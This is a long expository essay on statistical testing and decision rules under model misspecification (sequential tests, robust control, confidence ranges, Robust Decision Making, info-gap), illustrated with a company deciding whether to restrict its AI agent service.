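If a rare failure has probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. So if $n$ runs produce no failures, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. This is known as the rule of three. To support a rate under 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 runs with no failures, or about 47,000 runs with one. The rule also applies to time, so the company needs thirty years without an accident to support a claim that accidents happen less than once in ten years.

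The runs must also resemble the use the company wants to make a claim about. The company can conclude almost nothing about a determined attacker from thirty thousand harmless requests, because the attacker will keep trying requests until one works.

### Alarms that are right but useless

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only if the model being tested is exactly true. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached an alarm based on this inequality to software that corrects forecasts of quantities such as traffic and electricity use as new data arrive. The alarm's guarantee requires that the order of the observations carry no information. On artificial data that met this condition, the alarm went off in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data it went off in all 135 runs, though at most about 7 would be expected if the condition held.

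Those alarms were correct in the narrow sense that the data didn't meet the condition. But real forecasting errors rarely meet it, so the alarms were not a useful sign that the forecasts had got worse. Each alarm also made the software adapt more aggressively, which in one episode made the error twelve times as large as it was without the alarm. When Han and Qu replaced the detector with the kind that Shin and colleagues designed, the new detector also went off in all 135 runs.

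More data can make a test less reliable when the model is wrong. Spanos describes a simulation in which the model leaves out a steady trend. A test designed to wrongly reject the true value of one quantity 5% of the time did so 77% of the time with 50 observations and 97% of the time with 100.

The company would do better to test whether failures average at most two and a third a month, the point at which restricted operation becomes the better choice, than to test whether they average exactly one. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) cites methods of this type, which monitor whether a deployed system's risk has crossed a level that its operators set in advance. With this test, harmless errors in A, such as a true average of two, would rarely cause an alarm. But the test is slower to detect serious errors. If failures average four a month, it needs about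 six months to reach 20, whereas the original test needs 1.2 months.

The new test still assumes that failures are independent. If they come in the bursts of ten described earlier, one burst in the first month would raise the ratio to 41 and set off the alarm, even though unrestricted operation is still the right choice. The company should therefore run the whole test on old records or realistic simulations before relying on it. Han and Qu recommend that anyone reporting such a guarantee also report how often the alarm goes off on data where nothing has gone wrong.

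### Choosing the threshold

The threshold of 20 comes from the convention that a 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable, and nothing in the company's situation justifies that rate. Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test also accounts for the opposite mistake. If $\alpha$ is the tolerable chance of rejecting a true A and $\beta$ the tolerable chance of missing a true B, the tester rejects A when the ratio reaches about $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and accepts it when the ratio falls to about $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 10%, the limits are 18 and roughly 0.1. The test ends when the tester accepts A, which suits a factory deciding whether to ship a batch, but a company whose service keeps running has to keep testing.

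This still leaves $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be chosen. A better approach, from Wald's later work on decisions, is to start from the cost of each mistake. With the company's costs and a 5% prior on B, this gives the same break-even ratio of 15.2 as the earlier expected-utility calculation.

In this example it hardly matters whether the company uses a threshold of 15.2 or 20. Because failures come in whole numbers, no possible record in the first five months gives a ratio between the two. The thresholds first lead to different decisions at six months, if there have been 15 failures, which gives a ratio of about 16.4. At these costs, 20 is the right threshold for someone whose prior on B is about 3.8%, between the two managers' priors of 1% and 10%.

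The two thresholds no longer match if the losses or the prior change. If each month of delay under B caused a loss of 50 instead of 5, perhaps because failures could injure people, the break-even ratio would fall to about 1.5. One month with three failures would then justify restricting the service, but a company that stuck to the 5% convention would wait for stronger evidence. The convention is a poor guide here because it comes from scientific journals, where the worst outcome is usually a mistaken paper.

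A regulator can check the threshold of 20 without choosing a prior, much as bank supervisors count the days on which losses exceed a model's forecast. The threshold also applies when nobody knows what would replace A. The break-even ratio requires a second model with its own earnings, which a company that has rejected A because of one strange month doesn't have. The company knows that A is wrong but doesn't yet know whether it should restrict the service.

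Costs can also determine which CUSUM threshold to use. Suppose each false alarm leads to one restricted month, which costs 4. At a threshold of 20, false alarms cost about 0.026 a month on average. Raising the threshold to 1,200 saves nearly all of that, but it then takes 1.6 months longer to detect a jump to four failures a month, which costs about 8. The higher threshold is worthwhile only if such jumps happen less than about once in 25 years. A company that expects its customers, its attackers and its own software to change every year should accept more false alarms.

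### What no test detects

Every test described here relies on events that have already happened. Suppose the service behaves exactly as A predicts, except for a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of a disaster that A leaves out. A year without a disaster reduces the odds that this danger exists by only about 1%. Under the rule of three, the company would need 250 years without a disaster to show that the chance is below one in a thousand a month. It has to look for such dangers in other ways, such as examining how the safeguards work or deliberately attacking them.

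Some harms begin before there is evidence of them. A lender, for example, learns that a loan was a mistake only when the borrower stops paying. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes monitoring proxies in the meantime. This helps only while the proxies keep their usual relation to the outcome, which the lender can't confirm until the outcomes are known.

Other failures go undetected because the test doesn't measure what changed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit-risk models that takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks only which borrowers default. It ignores changes in that number by design, so its users need another test to detect a doubling of defaults. The company's ratio between B and A has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how failures cluster. Combining data can also hide a problem. When Li simulated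 a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, separate monitors for each topic detected it, but a monitor that pooled all the topics never did.

The measurements can also change. If a company's AI judge starts to mark more harshly after an update, the product will seem to have got worse. Li uses a fixed set of answers that people have already graded, and has the current judge mark them again at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so a growing gap between the judge's marks and the human ones must come from the judge. In his experiments, this method detected an unannounced change of judge in all 60 runs. When he gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

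The AI agent company could similarly plant known failures and count how many its monitoring system reports. This would reveal a system that misses four failures in five. But the company can plant only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of.

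## Allowing for error while the model is in use

Model A can pass every test and still be wrong, but the company has to decide each month how to run the service. Engineers deal with this kind of doubt by adding a safety margin, such as building a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. Decision theorists have proposed similar margins for probabilities. With these, the company keeps using its model but also asks how each action would turn out if the model were somewhat wrong.

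### The worst case over a set of models

Abraham Wald proposed the oldest of these rules. The company lists the models it takes seriously, works out an action's expected utility under each of them, and values the action at the lowest figure:

$$V(a) = \min_{m \in Q} \sum_o P(o \mid a, m)\, u(o).$$

Here $Q$ is the set of models. The company chooses the action with the highest worst-case value, which is why economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. If the set contains A and B, unrestricted operation is worth −2 and restricted operation is worth 3, so the company restricts the service. If the set instead contains every Poisson model with an average of one to two failures a month, the worst-case value of unrestricted operation is 10 − 3 × 2 = 4, so the company does not restrict the service.

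The rule doesn't use the probabilities of the models. A manager who thinks B is a remote possibility and one who thinks it is nearly certain will both restrict the service, as long as both include B in the set. The decision therefore depends only on which models are in the set, and the company restricts the service whenever one of them has an average above two and a third.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for the rule in 1989. They weakened the conditions behind expected utility enough to allow the popular choices between bets on Ellsberg's urn. A bet on red has a better worst case than a bet on black, because red wins a third of the time whatever the urn contains, while black might never win. "Black or yellow" has a better worst case than "red or yellow", because it always wins two thirds of the time, while "red or yellow" might win only a third of the time. But the axioms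 don't help anyone choose a set. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out, the set that Gilboa and Schmeidler derive is purely subjective and has no formal connection with what the person knows.

The set can also consist of priors. After a month with four failures, the two managers' probabilities for B are 11% and 59%. Levi's rule allows both ways of running the service, but the worst-case rule permits only one. Before the bad month, when neither manager puts B above 10%, unrestricted operation is worth at least 6.1, so the company continues it. Afterwards, its worst-case value is 1.7, so the company restricts the service.

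### Counting distant models for less

A model is either in Wald's set or out of it. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent borrowed a more gradual rule from control engineering in 2001. It considers every possible distribution of outcomes, but a distribution counts for less the further it lies from the working model. If $q$ is the working model, the value of an action is

$$V_\theta(a) = \min_p \left\{ \sum_o p(o)\, u(o) + \theta\, D(p \,\|\, q) \right\},$$

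where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One way to picture this is as a game against a hostile opponent, who may change the probabilities to hurt the company but pays for every change. The number $\theta$ sets the price. A small $\theta$ makes changes cheap and so expresses distrust of the working model, while an unlimited $\theta$ brings back ordinary expected utility.

Nobody has to search through all the distributions, because the minimum has a simple form:

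$$V_\theta(a) = -\theta \ln \sum_o q(o)\, e^{-u(o)/\theta}.$$

Under Model A, a month with $k$ failures is worth $10 - 3k$, and the sum comes to $e^{-10/\theta}$ times $e^{e^{3/\theta} - 1}$. The value of unrestricted operation is therefore

$$10 - \theta\left(e^{3/\theta} - 1\right).$$

Restricted operation is still worth 3, because its result is certain and the opponent can't change it. The opponent's best choice against unrestricted operation is another Poisson model, with an average of $e^{3/\theta}$ failures a month.

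| $\theta$ | Value of unrestricted operation | Failures a month in the opponent's model | Chance of confusing that model with A after one month | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 7 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 3.04 | 4.5 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 4% | under 0.01% |

The decision changes just below $\theta = 2$. By then the opponent's model is worse than Model B.

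The last two columns can be used to choose $\theta$. They give the chance that someone comparing the two models by their likelihood ratio would pick the wrong one, if each was equally likely to be true. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, credits Anderson and colleagues (2003) and Barillas and colleagues (2009) with the idea of calibrating distrust by an acceptable chance of this kind of mistake. The reasoning is that people should guard only against models that, if true, their data could not yet have revealed. If the company has six months of records and accepts a 20% chance of error, it should set $\theta$ at about 5 and carry on. With $\theta$ at 2, it would be guarding against a model that its records would almost certainly have revealed. A company with only one month of records should guard against more models, so the same 20% gives a $\theta$ of about 2.5, which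 lowers the value of unrestricted operation to 4.2.

This is a sensible way to set a number that otherwise means very little. But it measures how hard an error could be to detect, and the company also needs to know how much harm an undetected error could do.

The penalised rule has a bigger gap, because the opponent can't make anything happen that Model A rules out. Any distribution that allows such an event has an infinite penalty. If A leaves out a disaster that would lower utility by 100, no value of $\theta$ will protect the company from it. Suppose the company then adds the disaster to A, with a probability of one in a million a month. Expected utility falls by only 0.0001, but at $\theta = 5$ the penalised value falls by about 31, and the company restricts the service. The rule's decision about a rare disaster can therefore depend on a tiny probability that nobody can check.

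### Doubt among models and doubt about all of them

Wald's rule protects a company that might pick the wrong model from its list, while the penalised rule protects one whose only model might be inaccurate. A company can have both worries. The rule that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose applies the penalty to each model on the list and then takes the worst result:

$$V(a) = \min_{q \in Q}\, \min_p \left\{ \sum_o p(o)\, u(o) + \theta\, D(p \,\|\, q) \right\}.$$

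They call the models on the list "structured" because someone has a substantive reason for each. The other distributions are statistical devices with no theory behind them, and they form a "protective belt" around the list.

The two kinds of doubt together change the company's decision, though neither does alone. When the company was unsure only whether failures average one or two a month, unrestricted operation was worth at least 4. When it used Model A alone with $\theta$ at 5, unrestricted operation was worth 5.9. With both doubts, unrestricted operation is worth 10 − 2 × 4.1 = 1.8, so the company restricts the service.

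This result may seem odd, because unrestricted operation is the best choice under every model on the company's list. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat willingness to overrule a unanimous list as a sign that someone fears misspecification. They call a person neutral towards misspecification if he or she always follows the listed models when they agree, and they prove that only Wald's rule has this property within their family of rules. A person who uses Wald's rule therefore treats the list as if it were complete, even though the rule looks like the most pessimistic one available. A person who uses their penalised rule still trusts the models on simpler questions. If one event is at least as likely as another under every listed model, that person will bet on the first.

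The company could average the penalised values, using its probabilities for the models, instead of taking the outer minimum. With 5% on B and $\theta$ at 5, unrestricted operation is then worth 5.3, compared with 6.55 under plain expected utility. A company that does this hedges against errors in each model but weighs the models against one another as a Bayesian would. Formenti makes the same distinction, so a decision-maker can become more cautious either by penalising departures from each model less or by combining the models more pessimistically.

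One value of $\theta$ doesn't suit every model. Unrestricted operation has a slightly higher expected value under Model C, the common-fault model, than under A, but with $\theta$ at 5 its penalised value under C is only 0.8. The opponent has raised the chance of a common fault from 15% to 87%, a change so large that the company could detect it after one month with only a 14% chance of error. Using the same $\theta$ for both models therefore means distrusting C far more than A. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) shows that using the same $\theta$ for every model requires a separate axiom, Uniform Misspecification Concern. A company that replaces A with C should recalibrate $\theta$, or it may restrict the service merely because it kept the old value.

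### Distrust that grows when the models fit badly

So far $\theta$ has stayed the same whatever happens. In Lanzani's model, the decision-maker updates the probabilities of the listed models by Bayes' rule and separately adjusts the distrust of the whole list, according to how well the best model on it has explained the record. Written in terms of $\theta$, his main rule after $t$ periods is

$$\theta_t = \frac{c}{\text{average misfit}}, \qquad \text{average misfit} = \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{L_{\text{any}}}{L_{\text{list}}}.$$

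$L_{\text{list}}$ is the highest probability that any listed model assigns to the record, and $L_{\text{any}}$ is the highest that any distribution could assign to it. The constant $c$ sets how much misfit the decision-maker tolerates.

Suppose A is the only model on the company's list and $c$ is 3. The record 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 has a probability of about 8% under the distribution that fits it best, and about one in 107,000 under A. The average misfit is 1.82, so $\theta$ is 1.65 and unrestricted operation is worth 1.5, and the company restricts the service. The record 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 has the same total, but its average misfit is only 0.64, which gives a value of 5.8. The company can therefore react to the clustering, which cancelled out when it compared A with B, without having thought of Model C.

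This is a gradual alternative to replacing the model when it fails a test. Ortoleva's decision-maker and Cho and Kasa's bank trust the current model completely until they drop it. Lanzani's decision-maker trusts the list a little less with each surprise and never has to choose a replacement. The drawback is that distrust alone makes the company warier of the system but doesn't help it find the shared component.

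The rule also works badly at the start, when the best-fitting distribution just reproduces the short record. If the first month has two failures, the best-fitting distribution is one in which every month has two, so the company restricts the service. Even if A is true, there is a 26% chance of two or more failures in the first month.

Lanzani's case for the rule concerns the long run. His example is a gambler who can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out earns nothing. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the gambler considers only two models, one with a 90% chance of heads and the other with a 40% chance. The 40% model is closer to the truth, so a Bayesian becomes certain of it, bets on tails forever and loses 0.2 a round on average. Someone who knew nothing and stayed out would have done better. Under Lanzani's rule the gambler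 notices that even the better model fits badly, and with $c$ below 0.2 he stays out.

Lanzani calls a rule safe if its average payoff never ends up noticeably below what the decision-maker could have guaranteed. Maximising expected utility isn't safe. The opposite policy, always preparing for the worst model on the list, sacrifices too much payoff when one of the models is right. Lanzani proves that for any decision problem, his rule avoids both faults for some value of $c$, to within any small margin. He also shows that in some problems no rule can do this if the distrust built into it becomes vastly larger or smaller than the average misfit as the record grows.

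This is a serious objection to relying on expected utility alone. But it doesn't affect the company's choice between A and B, because the Bayesian company settles on A only when unrestricted operation is actually the better choice. The gambler was unlucky to have a list of models whose best-fitting one leads to bad decisions, and nobody can tell from a list alone whether it has this flaw. The theorem also doesn't specify the right $c$, which differs from one problem to another, so the company has to find it.

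The rule fits some evidence about real people. Many taxpayers treat their average tax rate as if it applied to the next dollar they earn, which should lead them to work too much when rates rise with income. Lanzani cites a study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020) in which about 40% of people held such beliefs but 20% fewer acted on them. He suggests that their tax bills kept surprising them, so they relied less on their theory. Distrust can also make a mistake worse. A buyer who doesn't realise that sellers with better goods ask for more will bid too low. When the buyer notices that something doesn't fit, the safe response is to bid even less, or nothing.

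The company would have a different problem after its burst, because it would regain its confidence without learning anything about its safeguards. It restricts the service in the sixth month and earns exactly 3, as A predicted. That month adds nothing to the misfit but counts in the average, so the average falls. After two restricted months, $\theta$ is 2.3, unrestricted operation is worth 3.9, and the company goes back to it. Lanzani finds the same cycle in a central bank whose models fit the results of a cautious policy well and those of an aggressive policy badly. The cycle does free the company from restricting the service and never seeing a reason to stop. But if restricted months produce no evidence about failures, the company should leave them out of the average and get its evidence some other way.

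### Higher stakes, wider sets

A person might rely on a single weather forecast when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not when deciding whether to sail. The philosopher Brian Hill developed this idea into the confidence approach, and Richard Bradley developed it further. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg apply it to hurricane insurance in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, after scientists at an insurance company asked them for help.

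Hurricane insurers have too little data to rely on past frequencies. The official record of hurricanes striking the Atlantic coast of the United States contains about 300 storms, only a third of them major. Insurers therefore depend on scientific models, and a review for the Florida regulator in 2007 collected 972 of them. One large modelling firm averages thirteen, weighting each by how well it would have predicted past periods. Roussos and colleagues object that the average hides how much the models disagree. The weights also rest on the same scarce data that made the models necessary. Statisticians have many ways to score a forecast, and different methods can rank the models quite differently.

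The confidence approach uses a series of ranges, each inside the next. The narrowest is a best guess that the insurer doesn't much trust, and the widest is one it would rely on even with a great deal at stake. The insurer decides how much is at stake in the contract, and its general level of caution determines how much confidence a decision with those stakes needs. The insurer then applies a rule such as maxmin expected utility to the range that matches that level of confidence.

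In the worked example, an insurer sells a single contract that pays £100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2025. Holding the money in reserve costs £5,000 a year, and the lowest acceptable price is £5,000 plus the expected payout.

| Method | Probability used | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the models | 0.72% | £5,720 |
| Average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | £6,440 |
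| Confidence approach, medium confidence | 0.68% to 0.76% | £5,760 |
| Confidence approach, high confidence | 0.61% to 0.91% | £5,910 |

The insurer judges the stakes to be fairly high, but not high enough to demand high confidence, so it charges at least £5,760. This differs little from the plain average, but the method gives the insurer a reason for the size of its margin, which the habit of doubling the probability does not. The work also divides naturally within a firm, with scientists setting the ranges, senior managers deciding how to measure stakes, and the shareholders' appetite for uncertainty determining the level of caution.

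The ranges still depend on judgment. One of the models in the example gives a probability of 0.92%, just outside even the high-confidence range. Roussos and colleagues want the scientists to consider how the models were built and why they disagree, and doing so may well justify leaving one out. But under a worst-case rule the price depends on the most extreme model in the range, so whoever decides where the range ends has a lot of power over it.

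The AI agent company could use the same method. Suppose its engineers have medium confidence that failures average between one and two a month, but high confidence only that they average between one and four. Medium confidence may be enough for an ordinary monthly decision. The worst value is then 4, so the company can carry on. It might demand high confidence before signing a contract that commits it to two years of unrestricted operation. The worst value is then −2 a month, so it should refuse the contract, even though its safeguards are the same.

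A person can reasonably want better evidence before a larger bet. Someone who maximises expected utility will object that this counts the stakes twice, because utilities already express them. But utilities express only how bad an outcome would be, and the range is needed to show how well the company knows its probability. The penalised rule also becomes more cautious as the stakes grow. If $\theta$ is 5 and every payoff in the example, including that of restricted operation, becomes two and a half times as large, unrestricted operation is barely worth more than restricted operation, and any further increase makes the company restrict the service. Under plain expected utility, or Wald's rule with a fixed set, the choice would not depend on the scale of the payoffs.

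### Caution, consistency and free information

The most common complaint about all these rules is that they are too cautious. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) concede in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that people who allow for too many ways in which a model could be wrong may be able to say little of value about the decision. The complaint is clearly justified for Wald's rule. If the company keeps A and B on its list and A is true, it gives up 4 a month for as long as it exists, because ten quiet years would not strictly rule out B. A penalty, a calibrated $\theta$ or a set that shrinks as evidence comes in would each reduce this loss.

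Another remedy is to look at regret, which is how much an action loses compared with the best alternative. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty*, start from rules that discard an option only if another beats it under every probability in the set. These rules can keep every option, which is little help to someone who has to choose, so they propose choosing a limited number of options that keep the largest possible regret small. Suppose the company takes failures to average between one and three a month and must pick one option. Wald's rule restricts the service, because carrying on unrestricted might earn only 1. But restricting would lose 4 if the average is one, while carrying on would lose only 2 if the average is three, so a company that minimises regret carries on. It restricts the service only if the average could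 exceed about 3.7. With both A and B in the set, restricting is still the better choice, because it could lose 4 while carrying on could lose 5.

Inconsistency over time is harder to remedy. Suppose the company gives Model B a probability of exactly 5%, so that unrestricted operation is worth 6.55. An auditor offers a free opinion on which model is true, but the chance that the opinion is right is unknown and could be anything from zero to one. The worst case is that the auditor is always right if the opinion names B, and always wrong if it names A. Either way, a company that applies Wald's rule to its updated probabilities will act as if B were certain, restrict the service and earn 3. It would therefore pay up to 3.55 a month to avoid hearing the opinion. A Bayesian would never need to do so, because a Bayesian who learns nothing useful carries on as before.

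The company would also abandon its own plan after hearing the auditor's opinion. Its best plan beforehand is to ignore the opinion, and that plan is worth 6.55 however reliable the auditor is.

One reply is that the company should stop considering some possibilities once the evidence arrives. Lanzani describes a rule that Epstein and Schneider proposed in 2007, which drops any combination of assumptions that explains the evidence much worse than the best one does. Suppose the company keeps only the levels of reliability that make the auditor's answer at least half as probable as the best-fitting level does. Then B's probability can't exceed 5.6% after either answer, and the company carries on. This works well here, but the result depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of a tenth, B's probability could be as high as 50%, and the company would restrict the service.

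Hansen and Sargent (2007) instead let the penalty change over time so that later choices stay consistent with earlier plans. Those changes don't depend on how well the model fits, so the company would gain consistency without the benefit of Lanzani's rule. Lanzani avoids the inconsistency by assuming that people look only at the current period, which is nearly true of the company's monthly choice but not of a two-year contract.

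The remaining reply is to choose the whole plan at the start and keep to it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume this in their main example to set aside the question of consistency. The company would write down, before the auditor reports, that it will ignore the opinion of anyone whose reliability it can't check. The plan is then worth 6.55, as long as somebody can hold the managers to it after the auditor names Model B.

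## Stress tests, good-enough standards and triggers set in advance

Setting a safety margin requires a model or an agreed list of models, and sometimes the parties to a decision can't agree on either. People who dislike a policy built on a forecast will attack the forecast, which may well have more flaws than the policy. Maven's Notebook's *Navigating the Unknown* (2023), a report of a talk on planning under deep uncertainty, describes the gridlock that follows when each side brings its own analysis. The company's two managers could argue at length about whether Model B's probability is 1% or 10%, although both figures are far below the 4/9 at which the decision changes.

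In the same talk, Robert Lempert of RAND recommended running the analysis backward. Planners start with a proposed plan, look for the conditions in which it would go wrong, and only then argue about how likely those conditions are.

### Running a plan through thousands of futures

RAND researchers developed this idea into Robust Decision Making around the year 2000. An analysis usually has five steps.

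1. The parties agree on their goals, the actions open to them, the things they can't control, and a computer simulation that connects these.
2. Analysts run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each a different combination of assumptions, without giving any of them a probability.
3. They look for the conditions that the bad runs have in common.
4. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and compare what each version gains and gives up.
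5. They add new plans and new futures, and repeat the exercise.

In the third step, called scenario discovery, analysts use statistics on many simulation runs to pick out the few scenarios that matter most to the choice, rather than relying on a handful of stories the planning team made up. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied this step to water management in California. No set of runs covers every combination of assumptions, so analysts should also search the gaps for a future that would overturn their recommendation.

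One of the most extensive applications concerned the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of its water a year equally between the upstream and downstream American states, and a 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep.) In 2010 seven states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began studying whether the river could keep meeting its obligations until 2060, and RAND helped them stress-test the river's management.

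The planners combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules to make 23,508 futures. They took some sequences from the historical record, others from evidence of the climate before river measurements began, and others from climate models. Lempert (2016) counts 26 measures of performance, from water supply to recreation. The planners concentrated on two of these when they searched for weaknesses. The average flow to the downstream states over any ten years had to reach 7.5 million acre-feet a year, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet.

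Existing management missed both targets in many futures. Lake Mead was in danger when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The planners noted that the historical record already contained such conditions. The upstream states were in danger from a decline in supply that appeared only in projections.

The planners then replaced fixed management with four plans that could respond to events. Each listed actions such as desalination, wastewater reuse and farm conservation, ranked by cost-effectiveness. Every year a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the last five years of flow, and began the next action on the list if these fell below set values. In the futures with declining supply, the two plans that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion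 a year. A plan that favoured the environment cost about $5 billion a year but protected Lake Mead less well. The states went ahead with the actions they were least likely to regret.

The study also found many futures in which none of the four plans was enough. In follow-up work published in 2015, Bloom estimated that the states would need more drastic measures, such as new ways of pricing water, if a severe decline in supply had a probability of about 30%. Probability was thus reintroduced at the end of the analysis as a break-even point, much like the company's 4/9.

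All 23,508 futures went through the same river simulation, so a mistake in that simulation would affect all of them, and running more futures would not reveal it. Robust Decision Making lets people plan without agreeing on probabilities, but it still needs a model of how actions lead to outcomes.

### A stress test for the company

The company could test its plans over a year in three futures. Failures may follow Model A, follow Model B, or come in the bursts described earlier, in which one month in ten has ten failures. The table gives average monthly earnings. "A bad month" is one with four or more failures.

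| Plan | Model A | Model B | Bursts | Largest loss against the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted all year | 7 | −2 | 7 | 5 |
| Restricted all year | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Restrict for the rest of the year after the first bad month | 6.6 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Restrict for the rest of the year after the second bad month | 7.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The plan in the third row does fairly well in every case. Its main weakness is bursts, because a single burst makes the company restrict a service it should have left alone. Waiting for a second bad month mostly removes that weakness, but the company then loses more if Model B is true. The managers can see this trade-off without assigning any probabilities.

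They still need a standard for choosing a plan. If they require earnings of at least 3 a month in every future, only the fully restricted plan passes. If they instead require that a plan never fall more than 2 short of the best plan, both plans that respond to bad months pass and the fully restricted one fails.

### Is "good enough" a rival to expected utility?

Researchers who use Robust Decision Making tend to recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the plan that gives acceptable results over the widest range of futures. They accept that people should maximise expected utility when the probabilities are well known. Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether robust satisficing is a real alternative to maximising expected utility when the probabilities are not well known.

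The good-enough standard has no record of success yet, because the policies it has helped to shape will take decades to play out. It would need such a record to be justified as just a useful rule of thumb, so Mogensen and Thorstad judge it as a principle of rational choice.

The best plan under someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. Worst-case rules guard against this, but they make the choice depend entirely on the most extreme probability. Choosing a plan that does well under *most* of the reasonable probabilities would avoid both problems, but "most" requires some way of measuring how large each part of the range is, and that measure looks very much like a probability. For example, if every value between the managers' 1% and 10% counts equally, the average is 5.5%, and the company is again maximising expected utility with a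 single figure.

A defender can reply that no value in the range is the correct one. Someone with vague evidence should have a vague opinion, so a measure of the range does not represent how likely each value is to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct value exists.

Planners who count futures, as most users of the method do, can't give this reply, because exactly one future will happen. Rosenhead and colleagues, who proposed an early measure of robustness in 1972, noted that using it was equivalent to treating all possibilities as equally likely and assigning a utility of one to every acceptable outcome and zero to the rest. Robust satisficing by counting futures is therefore expected utility maximization with very crude inputs.

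Those inputs can badly distort the count. Only 112 of the 1,959 flow sequences in the Colorado study came from climate models, so a plan that failed in all 112 and succeeded in the rest would have succeeded in 94% of the sequences. That figure reflects how many sequences each method happened to produce, not a judgment that climate change matters so little. The pass-or-fail utility also ignores how badly a plan fails. Against a standard of 3, the company fails equally whether it earns 2.9 or loses 2. Counting futures is therefore a poor way to choose a plan, worse than assigning probabilities openly. The conditions that make a plan fail are much more useful, because people can examine them without trusting the count.

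The economist Herbert Simon recommended satisficing, or settling for an acceptable result, as a way to end a search, because looking for something better takes time and effort. That reason has little force when the plans are already laid out for comparison. Taken literally, the rule would even allow a plan that is worse than another in every future, as long as both are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the standard as a minimum and using other criteria to choose among the plans that meet it.

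They find a better argument in voting theory. Suppose each probability in the range is a voter, and 60% of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. If someone splits the mixture into two versions, each may get 30% of the votes, and the tax wins with 40%. A rule that counts how often each plan comes first has this defect. If voters can approve every plan they find acceptable, splitting a plan does no harm.

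This argument works only if adding an option can't change which of the others are acceptable, but it easily can when the standard is regret. Suppose a salesman proposes a plan that would earn 9.5 under Model A and lose 10 under Model B. The plan is terrible, but it raises the best result under Model A, so both of the company's responsive plans now fall more than 2 short of the best and fail the test. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes, which are just as catastrophic when nothing better was available. I would not be as confident in a fixed standard of 3 here, because it rejects a plan that falls 0.7 short under Model B and earns more than twice as much as full restriction under Model A.

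Mogensen and Thorstad leave open whether robust satisficing is justified. Approval voting may be better than counting first places, but they consider the strongest obstacle to be that other voting methods need no standard of acceptability.

### How wrong may the estimate be?

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for people who have an estimate but don't know how wrong it is. They name a level of performance that they must reach. The robustness of an action is then the largest error in the estimate that still leaves the action at or above that level:

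$$\hat{\alpha}(a) = \max\left\{\alpha \ge 0 : \min_{u \in U(\alpha)} R(a, u) \ge r\right\}.$$

Here $R(a, u)$ is what action $a$ earns if the true value is $u$, $r$ is the required level, and $U(\alpha)$ contains every value within $\alpha$ of the estimate.

The company estimates one failure a month. If the true average is at most $\alpha$ higher, unrestricted operation earns at least $7 - 3\alpha$. If the company requires earnings of at least 3, the robustness is 1.33, the distance from the estimate to the break-even rate of 2.33 failures a month.

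Which option is more robust depends on how much the company has to earn. If it has to earn 3, restricted operation is more robust, because it earns that much at any failure rate. If it has to earn 4, restricted operation always falls short, while unrestricted operation can tolerate up to two failures a month. Ben-Haim (2010) uses reversals like this one to distinguish his theory from worst-case rules. Suppose the company thinks the average could be as high as three failures a month. A worst-case rule would choose restricted operation for its guaranteed 3. But if the company owes its bank 4 a month, Ben-Haim would choose unrestricted operation, because only that option might cover the debt.

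The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has been the theory's most persistent critic. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) proves that info-gap is a special case of Wald's worst-case rule, in which the decision-maker chooses the size of the range as well as the action. In *Response to Burgman and Regan*, Sniedovich (2014) adds that mathematicians had known info-gap's measure of robustness as the "radius of stability" since about 1960. Ben-Haim accepts that one can always describe an info-gap choice as a worst-case choice by picking a suitable range afterwards, but objects that real decision-makers can't adjust their beliefs about the range to suit the answer. Both seem to be right, and the dispute makes little difference to the company.

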